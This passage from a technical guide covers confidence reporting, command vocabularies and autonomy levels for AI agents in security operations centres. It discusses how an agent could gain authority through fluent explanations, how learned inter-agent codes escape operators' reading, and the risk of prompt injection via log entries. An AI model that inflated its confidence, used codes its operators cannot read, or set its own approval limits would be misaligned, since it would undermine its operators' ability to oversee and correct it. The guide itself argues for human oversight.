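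Others thought one number was not enough. MacDonald (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, proposed a separate object with one field for the source's reliability and another for the information's. Dave Cridland pointed out that a plausible report from an unreliable source calls for corroboration, while an implausible report from a reliable source calls for a follow-up question to that source. Neither rating can be recovered once the two are merged into one score. Keirstead replied that the committee was discussing only the credibility of the event and would have to deal with other measures one at a time. Kelley told the members in *STIX Confidence proposal nearing completion* that by early 2017 they had broadly agreed on the single number with compulsory conversions.

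Keirstead was right that tools need a common number, but that does not answer Wunder, because tools can exchange 72 without translating it into "confirmed by other sources". The simplest precaution is to keep the agent's original number, convert it only for display, and never read a displayed label back in as data. STIX's versioning rules help with this. Only an object's creator may issue a new version of it, so another tool that changes 72 to 85 must publish a new object, which should link to the old one. An organisation can also use STIX extensions to add separate fields for likelihood, analytic confidence and source reliability.

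Readers also need to know how a score was produced to interpret it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a service for sharing indicators, which are patterns such as a hostile address that suggest an attack. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) derives each score from checks modelled on the Admiralty code. A supposedly malicious indicator that appears on a list of known harmless ones scores 10. Otherwise it scores 90 if the organisation has seen it on its own networks, 70 if an analyst has verified it, 50 if another source confirms it, and 30 if none of these applies. A reader who knows only the conversion table would expect an indicator confirmed by another source to score at least 80. CISA suggests attaching a reference that explains the method, and an agent should do the same for its own scores.

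### How people read probability words

Like Kent's colleagues, the intelligence analysts Wark surveyed more than a decade later in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* often disagreed about what such words meant, although they generally agreed on "probable". According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most research finds that each person uses a given word fairly consistently, but that people differ from one another. "Likely" may mean at least 50% to one reader and at least 75% to another. Context, including how common the event seems, can also change a reader's interpretation. An analyst who knows that nearly all alerts are false may therefore take "likely" to mean less than the agent intends.

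Publishing a scale that defines probability terms does not by itself make readers interpret them consistently. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews studies of the scale that the UN's climate panel uses. The probabilities readers assigned to different terms overlapped, and some readers even reversed the order of the terms. Readers also interpreted high-probability terms as lower than intended and low-probability terms as higher. Giving them the table that converts terms to numbers reduced the inconsistency only slightly.

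Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers often ignore such tables. They compared four ways of presenting the ICD 203 figures, with 924 online participants. One put the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses their data and reports a later experiment on a NATO scale, in which 1,202 online participants read a hypothetical intelligence assessment with words alone, ranges alone, or both. The two groups that saw ranges came significantly closer to the intended meaning than the group that saw only words.

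An analyst triaging alerts at two in the morning has even less time to look up a scale than these participants had. The agent should therefore print the range beside the word in every finding, not just in a legend on a help page.

### Do language models know when they do not know?

The range helps only if the agent's likelihoods are accurate. A language model's "85% likely" may be unrelated to how often the model is right.

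*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test what information models can recall and whether they decline to answer when they lack it. When the test launched in November 2025, the firm found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

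Accuracy does not show whether a model guesses or declines when it cannot answer a question, so Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

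The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. If two models each answer 65 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 60% gives 21 wrong answers and declines 14 questions, while one with a rate of 20% gives 7 wrong answers and declines 28. Nearly a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about a tenth of the second's. An analyst who sees only confident answers from both could not tell the models apart.

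A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, since a model could achieve it by declining almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. The test also records only whether a model answers or declines, not a probability, so it cannot show whether statements marked 80% are true 80% of the time. And it covers remembered facts, whereas an agent doing triage has to interpret logs. The results are a good reason to doubt an agent's stated confidence, but an organisation can't use them to correct it.

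### Checking the agent's labels against outcomes

A SOC can measure calibration with its own records. It groups the agent's past verdicts by label, calculates the share of each group that proved true, and compares that share with the range the label represents.

Suppose the agent labelled 200 verdicts "likely", which means 55–80% under ICD 203. Between 110 and 160 should have proved true, but only 90 did, or 45%, so the label overstates the likelihood. Luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if each verdict had a 55% chance of being true, 90 or fewer would be true only about three times in a thousand. If 9 of 20 verdicts were true, the share would also be 45%, but luck alone would produce a result that low about a quarter of the time.

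That calculation treats the verdicts as independent. If sixty of the false ones came from the same misconfigured backup program, the agent has repeated one mistake, and the SOC should correct it before changing the label. An overall figure can also hide differences. The 90 true verdicts might be 70 out of 100 on phishing emails and 20 out of 100 on suspicious logins, in which case the label would be right for the emails but badly wrong for the logins.

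Deciding which verdicts "proved true" is the hard part. Analysts investigate the alerts that worry them, so a check that covers only investigated alerts will probably make the agent look better than it is. The SOC should also investigate a random sample of the rest, including alerts the agent called unlikely. It should count unresolved cases as a separate group, not as false alarms. When the model or sensors change, it has to repeat the check, because the old results describe a different agent.

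If the overstatement persists, the SOC can relabel such verdicts "roughly even chance" or adjust the agent's scores to match the observed frequencies. The SOC also has to check that the agent gives true attacks higher scores than harmless events, because calibration alone does not ensure this. If one alert in 10,000 is a true attack, an agent that gave every alert a likelihood of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the attack.

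### Words, numbers or both

The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the case for numbers, which are unambiguous and can be used in further calculations. It also notes that people's own numerical estimates tend to be overconfident.

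A range meets most of the British objection and is about as precise as a SOC can justify. With 200 resolved verdicts, the SOC can estimate how often a label proves true to within about seven percentage points either way. To tell 72% reliably from 75%, it would need about 3,400 verdicts at that one score, so a few dozen cases are too few to justify an agent displaying "72%".

Software needs the exact number, however, since it may have to rank a thousand alerts or combine several findings. The method of combining findings must suit the evidence. Keirstead suggested a weighted average of the confidence in each piece of data as the simplest case. Suppose that before seeing any evidence the agent considered an intrusion as likely as not, and that each of two sensors alone would raise the likelihood to 70%. The average is 70%, which is right if the second sensor merely repeats the first. If the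 sensors are independent, however, their agreement should raise the likelihood to about 84%. The agent therefore has to record the source of each piece of evidence as well as its confidence score.

It is best to use both words and numbers. The agent keeps its exact number for other software and shows people a word with its range, such as "likely (55–80%)", followed by a separate sentence on analytic confidence. Where space is short, as on a vehicle's display, the range can appear without the word, because participants in the NATO-scale experiment understood ranges alone better than words alone.

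### When the agent should answer "cannot judge"

Sometimes no range would be honest. Kent kept the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds he could not estimate. The Admiralty code has F and 6 for the same purpose. An agent should answer "cannot judge" in four situations:

- *An essential source is missing.* The laptop's sensor stopped reporting at 01:40, and an intruder may have switched it off.
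- *The sources conflict and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.* The laptop's log shows no login at 01:50, but the company's central login server shows one.
- *The case is unlike those the SOC has checked.* An agent tested on office laptops meets its first factory controller.
- *The range is too wide to guide a decision.* "Between 10% and 90%" would justify both ignoring the laptop and isolating it.

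"Cannot judge" is different from both 50% and 0. An agent that reports 50% has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. *Proposal* (2015), a message on the STIX mailing list, explains that zero confidence means somebody checked the information and does not believe it, while "unknown" means there is nothing to go on. *Confidence Mappings* (2017), from when the committee was working out its conversions, still left open whether the Admiralty's 6 should become a 0 or no value at all. OASIS chose to leave the value blank. That avoids turning ignorance into disbelief, but a blank field may also mean that nobody tried to fill it in, so the agent should state "cannot judge" in words. CISA's method never leaves the field blank, and gives 30, "doubtfully true", to an indicator when it has found no evidence for or against it.

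An agent that has not examined an alert can still give the base rate, the share of all alerts that turn out to be attacks, as long as it adds that it knows nothing about this particular alert. If the base rate is 0.01%, the agent could call any such alert "almost certainly harmless" and nearly always be right, but an analyst would take the phrase to mean that the agent had examined it.

When the agent labels an alert "cannot judge", it should ask the operator for help, naming the missing evidence and who could supply it. The interface must not group these alerts with harmless ones, because an intruder could then hide an attack by disabling a sensor.

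Operators will be tempted to insist on a figure. Kent describes officials who refused to accept that an estimate was impossible and threatened to get one from people who knew less. A compulsory percentage field creates the same pressure, and a language model will fill it in even when it has no basis for an estimate. An agent can also decline so often that analysts end up doing its work. The SOC should therefore track how often the agent answers "cannot judge", and how often an analyst then settles the case using evidence the agent already had.

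## Naming threats, actions and orders in a shared language

An agent's likelihoods can be well calibrated and still mislead an analyst if the two use the same term for different events. "Data theft" might mean that files have left the laptop, or only that a program tried to send them. Similarly, when the analyst tells the agent to isolate the laptop, the agent may pass the order to a security tool that cuts off more than she intended. Shared vocabularies reduce this risk by defining terms before an incident.

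### Naming the attack and the defence

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour drawn from real intrusions. It lists attackers' aims, called tactics, such as stealing data, and the ways they achieve them, called techniques, each of which has a code. If malware on the finance laptop is sending files out over the same connection that the attacker uses to control the malware, the agent can label the activity T1041, "Exfiltration Over C2 Channel". An analyst can then find every case labelled T1041 in the past year, whichever product raised the alert.

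In ATT&CK, "C2" (command and control) is the attacker's link to the malware, while on a military platform it is the agent's link to its own commanders. "C2 link lost" could therefore mean that the attacker has lost contact with the malware or that the commanders have lost contact with the agent, so an interface used in both settings should specify which link was lost.

An ATT&CK code names only a kind of behaviour. It doesn't identify the machine, the time or the evidence, and the agent has to state separately how likely the behaviour is (STIX can carry a confidence score alongside the code). The code also doesn't establish that the behaviour is an attack. For example, T1046, "Network Service Discovery", covers probing machines to see which services they offer, which an organisation's own administrators also do.

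MITRE also has a companion catalogue of defensive measures, D3FEND. It groups them under aims such as detecting, isolating and evicting, and connects them to attack techniques through the things both affect, such as files, processes and network traffic. An agent that starts from T1041 can follow the link through outgoing traffic to measures that filter such traffic. D3FEND does not show whether filtering will work against this malware or how much it will disrupt the finance department. "Outbound traffic filtering" is also only a kind of measure, and an order must specify a machine, a time and a list of exceptions.

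### OpenC2, field by field

OASIS, which maintains STIX, also publishes OpenC2, a language for orders. An OASIS committee approved the *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019), and OASIS issued a draft of version 2.0 in May 2024. The following description is based on that draft.

The **action** is one of twenty verbs, including "deny", "contain", "delete" and "restore". Organisations can add their own targets and arguments but not their own verbs. "Contain" means isolating something so that it can't reach or change anything else, while "deny" means preventing a particular event, such as one connection. An analyst who wants to block only the unfamiliar server should therefore order "deny".

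The **target** is what the action affects. Each order has exactly one type of target, which may be a device, a file, a process, a range of addresses or an earlier order. An operator cancels an earlier order by making it the target of a new one.

The **arguments** cover timing, the kind of response the sender wants, and a comment for human readers. An order with no times starts at once and never ends, so an analyst who forgets the duration isolates the laptop indefinitely. Durations are in milliseconds, so a developer who enters 60, thinking in minutes, isolates it for 60 milliseconds instead of an hour.

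The **actuator** is the tool that carries out the order. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.1* has a field where an order can name a particular actuator. The 2.0 draft replaces that field with a "profile", which names a function such as packet filtering or endpoint response. If the sender leaves the profile out, a tool with several profiles carries out the order under each one that accepts that action and target, so a single order might have more than one effect.

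The **response status** is a number. A status of 102 means the tool has accepted the order but not finished it, and 200 means the order succeeded. Other codes cover a malformed order, a missing authorisation, a target the tool can't find, a function it doesn't have, and an internal error. There is no code for a partly completed order.

OASIS assumes that somebody has already detected the event, decided to act and checked that the action is warranted. An OpenC2 log therefore records what the agent ordered, but not why, unless the sender fills in the comment or links the order to a finding.

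### An order to isolate a laptop for an hour

At 05:40 the analyst decides to isolate the finance laptop for 60 minutes. The payroll run finishes at six, so her "not before six" becomes a start time of 06:00. She also wants to keep the management link, the connection through which the SOC controls the laptop. Without it, the agent on the laptop could not report back or receive an order to end the isolation early.

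The core language has no argument for exceptions, so this organisation has defined one in its own profile, "x-soc". In plain notation, with ordinary clock times, the order reads:

```
request_id:          order-0112
from:                duty analyst, SOC
to:                  agent on FIN-014
action:              contain
target:              device FIN-014
start_time:          06:00
duration:            60 minutes
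response_requested:  complete
profile:             x-soc
x-soc / block:       all network traffic
x-soc / keep_open:   management server
comment:             Suspected data theft (T1041). Payroll ends at 06:00.
```

The agent acknowledges it immediately:

```
request_id:          order-0112
status:              102 (processing)
status_text:         Accepted. Will isolate FIN-014 from 06:00 to 07:00.
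```

Just after six it reports a partial success:

```
request_id:          order-0112
status:              500 (internal error)
status_text:         PARTLY DONE. FIN-014 can still reach the internet.
x-soc / done:        cable and Wi-Fi traffic blocked at 06:00:02
x-soc / kept:        management link open, tested at 06:00:03
x-soc / not_done:    mobile modem did not respond to the shutdown command
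x-soc / effect:      data still leaving through the modem
x-soc / needed:      a person to switch off the modem
```

Neither 200 nor 500 describes this result properly. The organisation chose 500 because other software may read only the number, and a 200 could lead it to close the incident while data are still leaving. Software may respond to a 500 by sending the order again, but that does little harm here because the start time is fixed, so a repeated order still ends at seven. The analyst's screen should show "partly done" and the effect first, and the number should appear only in the log.

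If an isolation order has no expiry time, a harmless laptop may stay cut off because everybody has forgotten it. An expiry time prevents this, but it may also let an infected laptop back online if nobody renews the order. The agent should therefore warn the analyst before the order expires.

Commercial tools show why the order has to spell out its exceptions. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, a device isolated by Defender stays connected to the Defender service. Red Canary, a security company whose service can operate Defender, offers "full" and "selective" isolation, according to its *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. Selective isolation applies the exceptions the organisation has set up, but becomes full isolation if there are none. An analyst who chose "selective" to protect the payroll connection would cut it off if nobody had set up an exception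 for it.

A system can also accept an order long before carrying it out. Red Canary's *Contain Threats with Network Isolation* explains that an isolation request for an offline device waits in a queue until the device reconnects. If the laptop is switched off at six and reconnects at nine, the analyst's hour has passed. The agent should show the order as waiting and ask her whether it still applies.

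### CACAO playbooks and steps for people

OpenC2 expresses single orders, but a response to an incident usually takes several steps, some of them by people. CACAO is a standard format for playbooks that software can read, and OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks v2.0* (2023) is its current specification. Each action step names who or what carries it out and what it affects. OASIS notes that either can be an individual, a group, an organisation or a device. For a person's step the command is an instruction in ordinary language. A playbook for the laptop might run as follows:

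1. The agent saves a copy of the laptop's memory.
2. The payroll manager confirms that the run has finished.
3. The agent sends the isolation order.
4. If any connection is still open, the technician on call switches it off by hand.

Writing the second and fourth steps into the playbook assigns each one to a named person and gives it a place in the sequence and an entry in the log. The playbook's author should also set how long to wait at the second step and what happens if the payroll manager is asleep. Software can run the other steps. SOARCA, which the open-source project COSSAS released in March 2024, reads CACAO playbooks and carries out the commands in them.

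In an August 2024 draft on putting OpenC2 orders inside CACAO steps, OASIS warned that the two standards use "target" differently. The order's target is the laptop, while the target of the step containing it is the software that receives the order. "Agent" can also be confusing, because in CACAO it means whoever or whatever carries out a step, so the payroll manager is an agent too. An operator's screen should use "laptop to isolate" and "done by" instead of "target" and "agent".

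The draft also stores the order in base64, which encodes it as an unbroken string of letters and digits. This protects the order from corruption, but an analyst reviewing the playbook can't see whether the string means "contain" or "delete", so the interface has to decode it. The draft doesn't specify where the tool's response goes or how a later step could depend on it. Step 4 depends on that response, so an organisation that wants this step will have to build the connection itself.

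### Messages that agents learn for themselves

People wrote all of these vocabularies. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) showed that agents trained in the CybORG simulator can also develop a code of their own.

The simulated company network was divided into zones, each defended by one agent that could see only its own machines. A scripted attacker started among the users' computers and tried to reach a server in the operational zone. The defenders could inspect a machine ("analyse"), remove a malicious process, restore a machine or block traffic between zones. They lost 0.1 points for a captured user machine, 1 for a more important one and 10 for the server. Some defensive actions also lost them points. A perfect score was close to zero.

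At each step an agent chose both an action and a message. In training the message was an ordinary number, which let the learning algorithm trace a bad result back from the agent that received the message to the agent that sent it, and adjust both. After training, the agent rounded the number to a single bit, where 0 meant sending nothing. Longer messages did not improve the results.

In the simplest games, the agents signalled port scans (probes for open services) early in training but never settled on a consistent code. Contractor (2024), in a master's thesis of the same title, explains that the agents learned to guess when the attacker would strike, so they hardly needed each other. The researchers then gave the bit part of its meaning by changing the rules so that an agent could analyse a machine only if it had detected a threat itself or received a message.

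The table gives average scores for these agents and for agents trained with QMix, which uses information about the whole network during training but no messages. In every case the defenders detected only half of the attacker's break-ins. The last row comes from the thesis.

| Simulated network | One-bit messages | QMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Small, with an ordinary user creating false alarms | −18.4 | −32.7 |
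| Large | −26.4 | −43.4 |
| Small, with half of all port scans missed | −68.7 | −9.6 |

The bit was useful as long as the agents had something reliable to signal. On the small network, Contractor also trained agents by the same method without messages, and they scored −16.9, compared with −3.6 for the agents with messages. This is better evidence for the messages than the comparison with QMix, because the training method was the same. But the messages were not the only difference, since the agents without them, like those trained with QMix, could analyse machines at any time. The result also depended heavily on the simulator detecting every port scan. When it missed half of them, cooperation broke down and the agents did far worse than those trained with QMix (last row).

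This code is hard for an operator to interpret because its meaning exists only in the trained networks of the sender and the receiver. Contractor worked out what a 1 meant by replaying games and looking at what came before and after it. The operational agent sent a 1 when it saw a port scan, and the other agent then analysed its own machines. An ordinary user's harmless scan also produced a 1. An operator who saw only a 1 in the log couldn't tell whether it meant a scan or a break-in, or whether an attacker or a colleague had caused it. Retraining might also change the code without any sign in the log.

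A SOC could build a translation in the same way, by recording each message with what the sender had observed and what the receiver did next. The screen might then read "operational agent signalled a probable port scan; user agent is checking its machines". Such a translation is a guess from past cases, so it needs checking against new ones. The collapse in the last row suggests that it may fail when the sensors get worse and the operator needs it most.

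It would be safer for designers to fix what each message means before the agents use it. An agent could send "T1046, operational server, 02:14", which would take up almost no bandwidth on an office network. Where bandwidth is scarce, the designers can number the twenty or so messages the agents need and have them send only the number, which takes five bits. The operator can read that code because a person wrote the list. A learned code is opaque to the operator, so it is worth using only if it performs much better than such a list. Contractor and colleagues compared theirs with QMix, not with messages that people had designed.

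### Fixed vocabulary or ordinary language

Language models let analysts and agents communicate without special vocabularies. An analyst can type "cut that laptop off for a bit" and the agent can act on it, which is quick and needs no training. Ordinary language can also cover situations that the vocabularies' designers didn't foresee. None of OpenC2's twenty verbs expresses "leave payroll alone until Maria says the figures look right", and a new kind of attack has no ATT&CK code when it first appears. An agent limited to the catalogue would have to pick the nearest code, which could send the analyst looking for the wrong thing. The agent should be able to report "no matching technique" and describe what it saw.

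Fixed words are most useful after something has gone wrong. An order to isolate a machine "for a bit" could mean ten minutes or a day, so an investigator reading the log can't tell whether the agent disobeyed. With fixed words, she can find every isolation from the past year by searching for "contain". In free text, she would also have to search for "quarantine", "cut off", "take offline" and any other terms her colleagues used. Software can also check a structured order against a rule, such as "never contain the login server", before the order runs.

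However, the same order can have different effects on different tools. For example, "contain device" can leave different connections open depending on the tool. A SOC should test each order on each tool it uses and record what happened to the machine.

### From free text to an order the operator can check

The two approaches work better together. The operator writes in ordinary language, the agent turns the text into a structured order, and the operator sees that order before it runs. For the laptop:

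1. The analyst types "isolate the finance laptop for an hour once payroll is done, but keep our access".
2. A language model fills in the fields. It finds two laptops in the finance department and asks which one she means.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, checks the result. The device must exist, the duration must be present, and the tool must support the order. An OpenC2 tool can list the actions and targets it accepts, so the software can ask before sending anything.
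4. The screen shows: "Isolate FIN-014 from 06:00 to 07:00. Keep the management server connected. Block everything else." It marks 06:00 as the agent's own reading of "once payroll is done".
5. The analyst corrects or confirms the order, and the agent sends exactly what she confirmed.

The sentence in step 4 should come from a fixed template filled in from the order's fields. If the language model wrote the sentence, it could put the wrong laptop in the fields and still name the one she meant in the sentence. The template can only describe what the tool is about to receive. To guard against prompt injection, the model should build orders only from the operator's text, not from log entries.

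The log should keep the analyst's original sentence as well as the order. If the wrong laptop goes offline, an investigator can then see whether the analyst named the wrong machine, the model misread her sentence, or the tool deviated from the order.

Checking an order takes a few seconds, which is too long when a program is erasing disks. For such cases, operators can write and check orders in advance, then let the agent send them or send them by pressing a single button. An operator can't judge an order whose terms are still ambiguous, whatever else she needs to see before approving it.

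## Deciding which tasks the agent may do alone

An agent should ask before carrying out some orders, even when they are clear. Somebody has to decide beforehand which orders these are, and a single setting for the whole agent is not enough, even if the agent has only one job. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message.

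Many organisations have never explicitly decided which tasks an agent may do alone. In Bromiley's survey, which Zeltser cites, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy. A team without a policy has to look through the tool's settings and ask whoever configured it to find out what its agent may do.

### A procedure for dividing the work

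1. *Break the job into kinds of action.* "Deal with phishing" is a job. Reading a mailbox, moving a message and deleting it are kinds of action. Each kind should be narrow enough that a mistake costs roughly the same every time, so isolating a laptop and isolating the login server are separate kinds, although the order in both cases is "contain".
2. *Rate each kind.* The ratings cover reversibility (how long it takes to restore the earlier state, and what stays lost), the cost of an error, and the cost of delay, which is the harm an attacker does while the agent waits for an answer.
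3. *Set an autonomy level*, which is how far the agent may act without a person's decision.
4. *Name the accountable person*, who answers for what the agent does at that level.
5. *State what reopens the decision*, including a date on which the permission expires.

People have to decide which tasks the agent may do alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that decided for itself would tend not to ask about serious actions it had misjudged as minor.

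For the third step, Zeltser offers five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars and summarised in his article for the training organisation SANS. At *Manual*, a person does everything. At *Advisory*, the agent recommends and a person acts. At *Supervised*, the agent carries out each action once a person has approved it. At *Conditional*, it acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At *Independent*, it acts alone and a person audits the results. Zeltser considers the move from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because Conditional is the first level at which the agent can take an action that nobody has approved.

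The company with the finance laptop might fill in the table like this. The trigger in the email row is Zeltser's example, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Kind of action | Undoing a mistake | Cost of error | Cost of delay | Level | Accountable person | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search logs** | Nothing to undo, though data may leak | Low | Low | Independent | SOC manager | Access to a new source of data |
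| **Quarantine an email** | Minutes | Low | Medium | Conditional | Head of office systems | Two legitimate messages removed in a quarter |
| **Isolate an office laptop** | Minutes | Medium | High | Conditional | SOC manager | Two wrong isolations in a month |
| **Isolate a central server** | An hour or more | High | High | Supervised | Head of IT operations | A change in what the server does |
| **Wipe a computer** | Impossible without a backup | High | Low once isolated | Supervised | Head of IT operations | A failed test of the backups |
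| **Delete security logs** | Impossible | High | None | Manual | Head of security | Nothing short of a new policy |

An action's rating depends on what the agent has already done. Wiping an infected laptop is less urgent once the laptop is off the network, because the attacker can do little more with it, and the company can wait until morning for a person to decide. A reversible first step can therefore give people time to consider an irreversible second one. Redesigning an action can also change its rating. Zeltser suggests that messages removed by the phishing agent go to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, which makes it reasonable to let the agent handle routine removals alone.

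### Three schemes compared

Zeltser's matrix is mainly a way of recording such decisions. It has one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, including workflows where a person still approves everything. Its five columns list the autonomy level, the accountable person, the gate at which a person can approve, override or roll back an action, the harm that remains possible, and what reopens the decision. Within a row, each class of action (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting) gets its own autonomy level. A sent message can't be recalled, for example, and an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices.

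These classes are convenient but too coarse for containment. Isolating a laptop and isolating a hospital's records server are both "writes", so a SOC has to divide the class further. Zeltser suggests weighing how far the damage from a mistake would spread against how fast somebody could reverse it. The matrix draws on established practices, such as regular reviews of employees' access and policy exceptions that expire. These practices are a good basis for a record of permissions, but they don't show whether teams that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

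*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) divides a SOC's work into 29 functions: 13 for observing the network, 11 for deciding and acting, and 5 for learning from incidents. It classifies each function by its demands on the analyst, based on the kind of thinking it needs (fast, slow or none), how much attention it takes, and whether it must be done by one analyst, several together, or analysts with the rest of the business. Most functions need slow thinking or close attention. Very few combine fast thinking, little attention and a single analyst, the conditions that most favour automation.

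Yaich and colleagues set out four roles for agents. An Assistant recommends and summarises but never acts independently. An Auto-Pilot carries out scripted actions in stable conditions. A Companion reasons alongside the analyst on harder problems. An Operator decides and acts under limited delegation, for instance to contain an attack in real time. They also add a thirtieth function, overseeing the agents, which includes challenging their conclusions and adjusting their settings. This addition is useful because planners may otherwise count the hours an agent saves but overlook the hours people spend supervising it.

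The scheme's weakness is that an action can take little thought and still be dangerous. Yaich and colleagues list "execution of cyber actions" among the strong candidates for automation because it takes little thought, but pressing the button that isolates a server can stop a factory. Their scheme handles this only if the SOC keeps the functions separate, so that people estimate an action's impact and select it, and the agent only executes it. They derived the functions from current practice in several industries and had experts review them, but left building the agents and testing them in working SOCs to future research.

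The third scheme ties autonomy to trust. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a formula in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The two λs are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the agent explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is. Human involvement is 1 minus autonomy. An autonomy score of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to an agent that acts with approval, 0.7 to 0.8 to one that asks only in exceptional cases, and 0.9 or more to one that people only audit.

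The formula sensibly requires more trust before an agent can act alone on hard or risky tasks, but it can still allow dangerous actions. Suppose an agent wants to wipe a hospital's records server. The risk is 1, the complexity is 0.8, both weights are 0.5, and the staff trust the agent at 0.9. The formula gives an autonomy score of 0.91, so the agent may go ahead alone. If trust is 1, risk has no effect on the score. And because explanations count towards trust, an agent could gain authority by explaining itself more fluently, even if it became no more accurate.

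Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework in simulated attacks on a port, with teams of four attackers and ten defenders. The defenders used CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's models. At first they checked everything it produced, and later they let it handle routine work and isolate some machines under supervision. The share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, the time to investigate an incident from three hours to one, and the average time to respond from eight hours to ninety minutes. Analysts also had to reverse some blocks that CyberAlly imposed by mistake. The results are encouraging for the assistant but do not test the formula, because the defenders extended CyberAlly's authority as their confidence grew. The defenders also gained experience, which may account for some of the improvement.

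| Scheme | What sets the level | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zeltser** | Spread of damage against speed of reversal | Classes of action too coarse for containment | Established security practice |
| **Yaich and colleagues** | Thinking, attention and coordination the task needs | An easy task may be a dangerous one | Expert review of the list of functions |
| **Mohsin and colleagues** | Complexity, risk and trust | High trust can cancel high risk | Simulated exercises with one assistant |

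A SOC can use the 29 functions to find the work where analysts most need relief, and the matrix to record what the agent may do there. Trust is better used to decide whether an agent may move up a level than to offset the harm an action could cause.

### A rule for acting or asking

None of these schemes puts a price on waiting. The following rule does, with invented figures that only illustrate the method.

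When an agent proposes to isolate a machine, it can act at once or ask a person first. Asking is costly if the attack is real, because the attacker carries on in the meantime. If p is the likelihood of an attack, D the harm per minute and t the delay for approval in minutes, waiting costs p × D × t on average. Asking pays off if there is no attack and the person notices. If r is the chance that she catches the mistake and C is the cost of a wrong isolation, waiting saves (1 − p) × r × C on average. The agent should therefore act at once if

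p × D × t > (1 − p) × r × C

If p is 0.9, D is $500, t is 12 and r is 0.8, waiting costs $5,400. If wrongly isolating a laptop would cost $20,000, waiting saves only $1,600, so the agent should isolate it immediately. If the same evidence pointed to isolating a central server, where a mistake would cost $200,000, waiting would save $16,000, so the agent should ask first.

The answer is sensitive to the other figures, as the table shows.

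| Assumption | Waiting costs | Saves, laptop | Saves, server | The agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original figures** | $5,400 | $1,600 | $16,000 | Isolate the laptop, ask about the server |
| **Only 60% of such alerts are attacks, though the agent reports 90%** | $3,600 | $6,400 | $64,000 | Ask about both |
| **Approval takes 55 minutes** | $24,750 | $1,600 | $16,000 | Isolate both |
| **The operator catches one mistake in five** | $5,400 | $400 | $4,000 | Isolate both |
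| **The operator wrongly refuses one real attack in ten, which then runs for five more hours** | $18,900 | $1,600 | $16,000 | Isolate both |

Poor calibration does the most damage here because nothing on the screen reveals it. The agent applies the rule correctly to a wrong number and isolates laptops it should have asked about. With the original figures, the agent should act at once if the likelihood is above about 73% for the laptop or 96% for the server. These thresholds let it work with a range when it can't justify an exact number. If it can report only "very likely (80–95%)", the whole range is above the laptop's threshold and below the server's, so it should still isolate the laptop and ask about the server. "Likely (55–80%)" falls on both sides of the laptop's threshold, so the agent should ask.

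The last three rows favour autonomy because the human side is working badly, which is a poor reason to grant it. Isolating the server at once costs $20,000 on average in wrongful isolations. Asking the operator costs more, $28,750 including the mistakes the operator misses, if the delay is 55 minutes, the average time an alert waits for an analyst in Kohgadai's survey. If the SOC puts somebody on call who answers in 12 minutes, that figure falls to $9,400. The rule picks the better of two options under present conditions. The SOC may do better by changing those conditions, and it may also have a third option, such as blocking only the server's outgoing traffic while a person decides.

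The rule leaves out several things. Harm rarely accrues at a steady rate. A program that erases disks, for example, may do all its damage in the first two minutes, after which acting quickly doesn't help. An attacker who learns the thresholds can also plant evidence that pushes p over them, so that the agent cuts off healthy machines. Finally, the rule uses average losses and considers one machine at a time. If a single clue pointed to fifty laptops, there would be a one-in-ten chance that it was misleading and that isolating them all would lose a million dollars. Closing a whole department may also cost more than fifty separate isolations. The permission should therefore include a limit, such as five isolations an hour.

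The agent shouldn't estimate D and C either. The people who run payroll, for example, know what stopping it would cost and should supply that figure before an incident.

### Showing and enforcing the allocation

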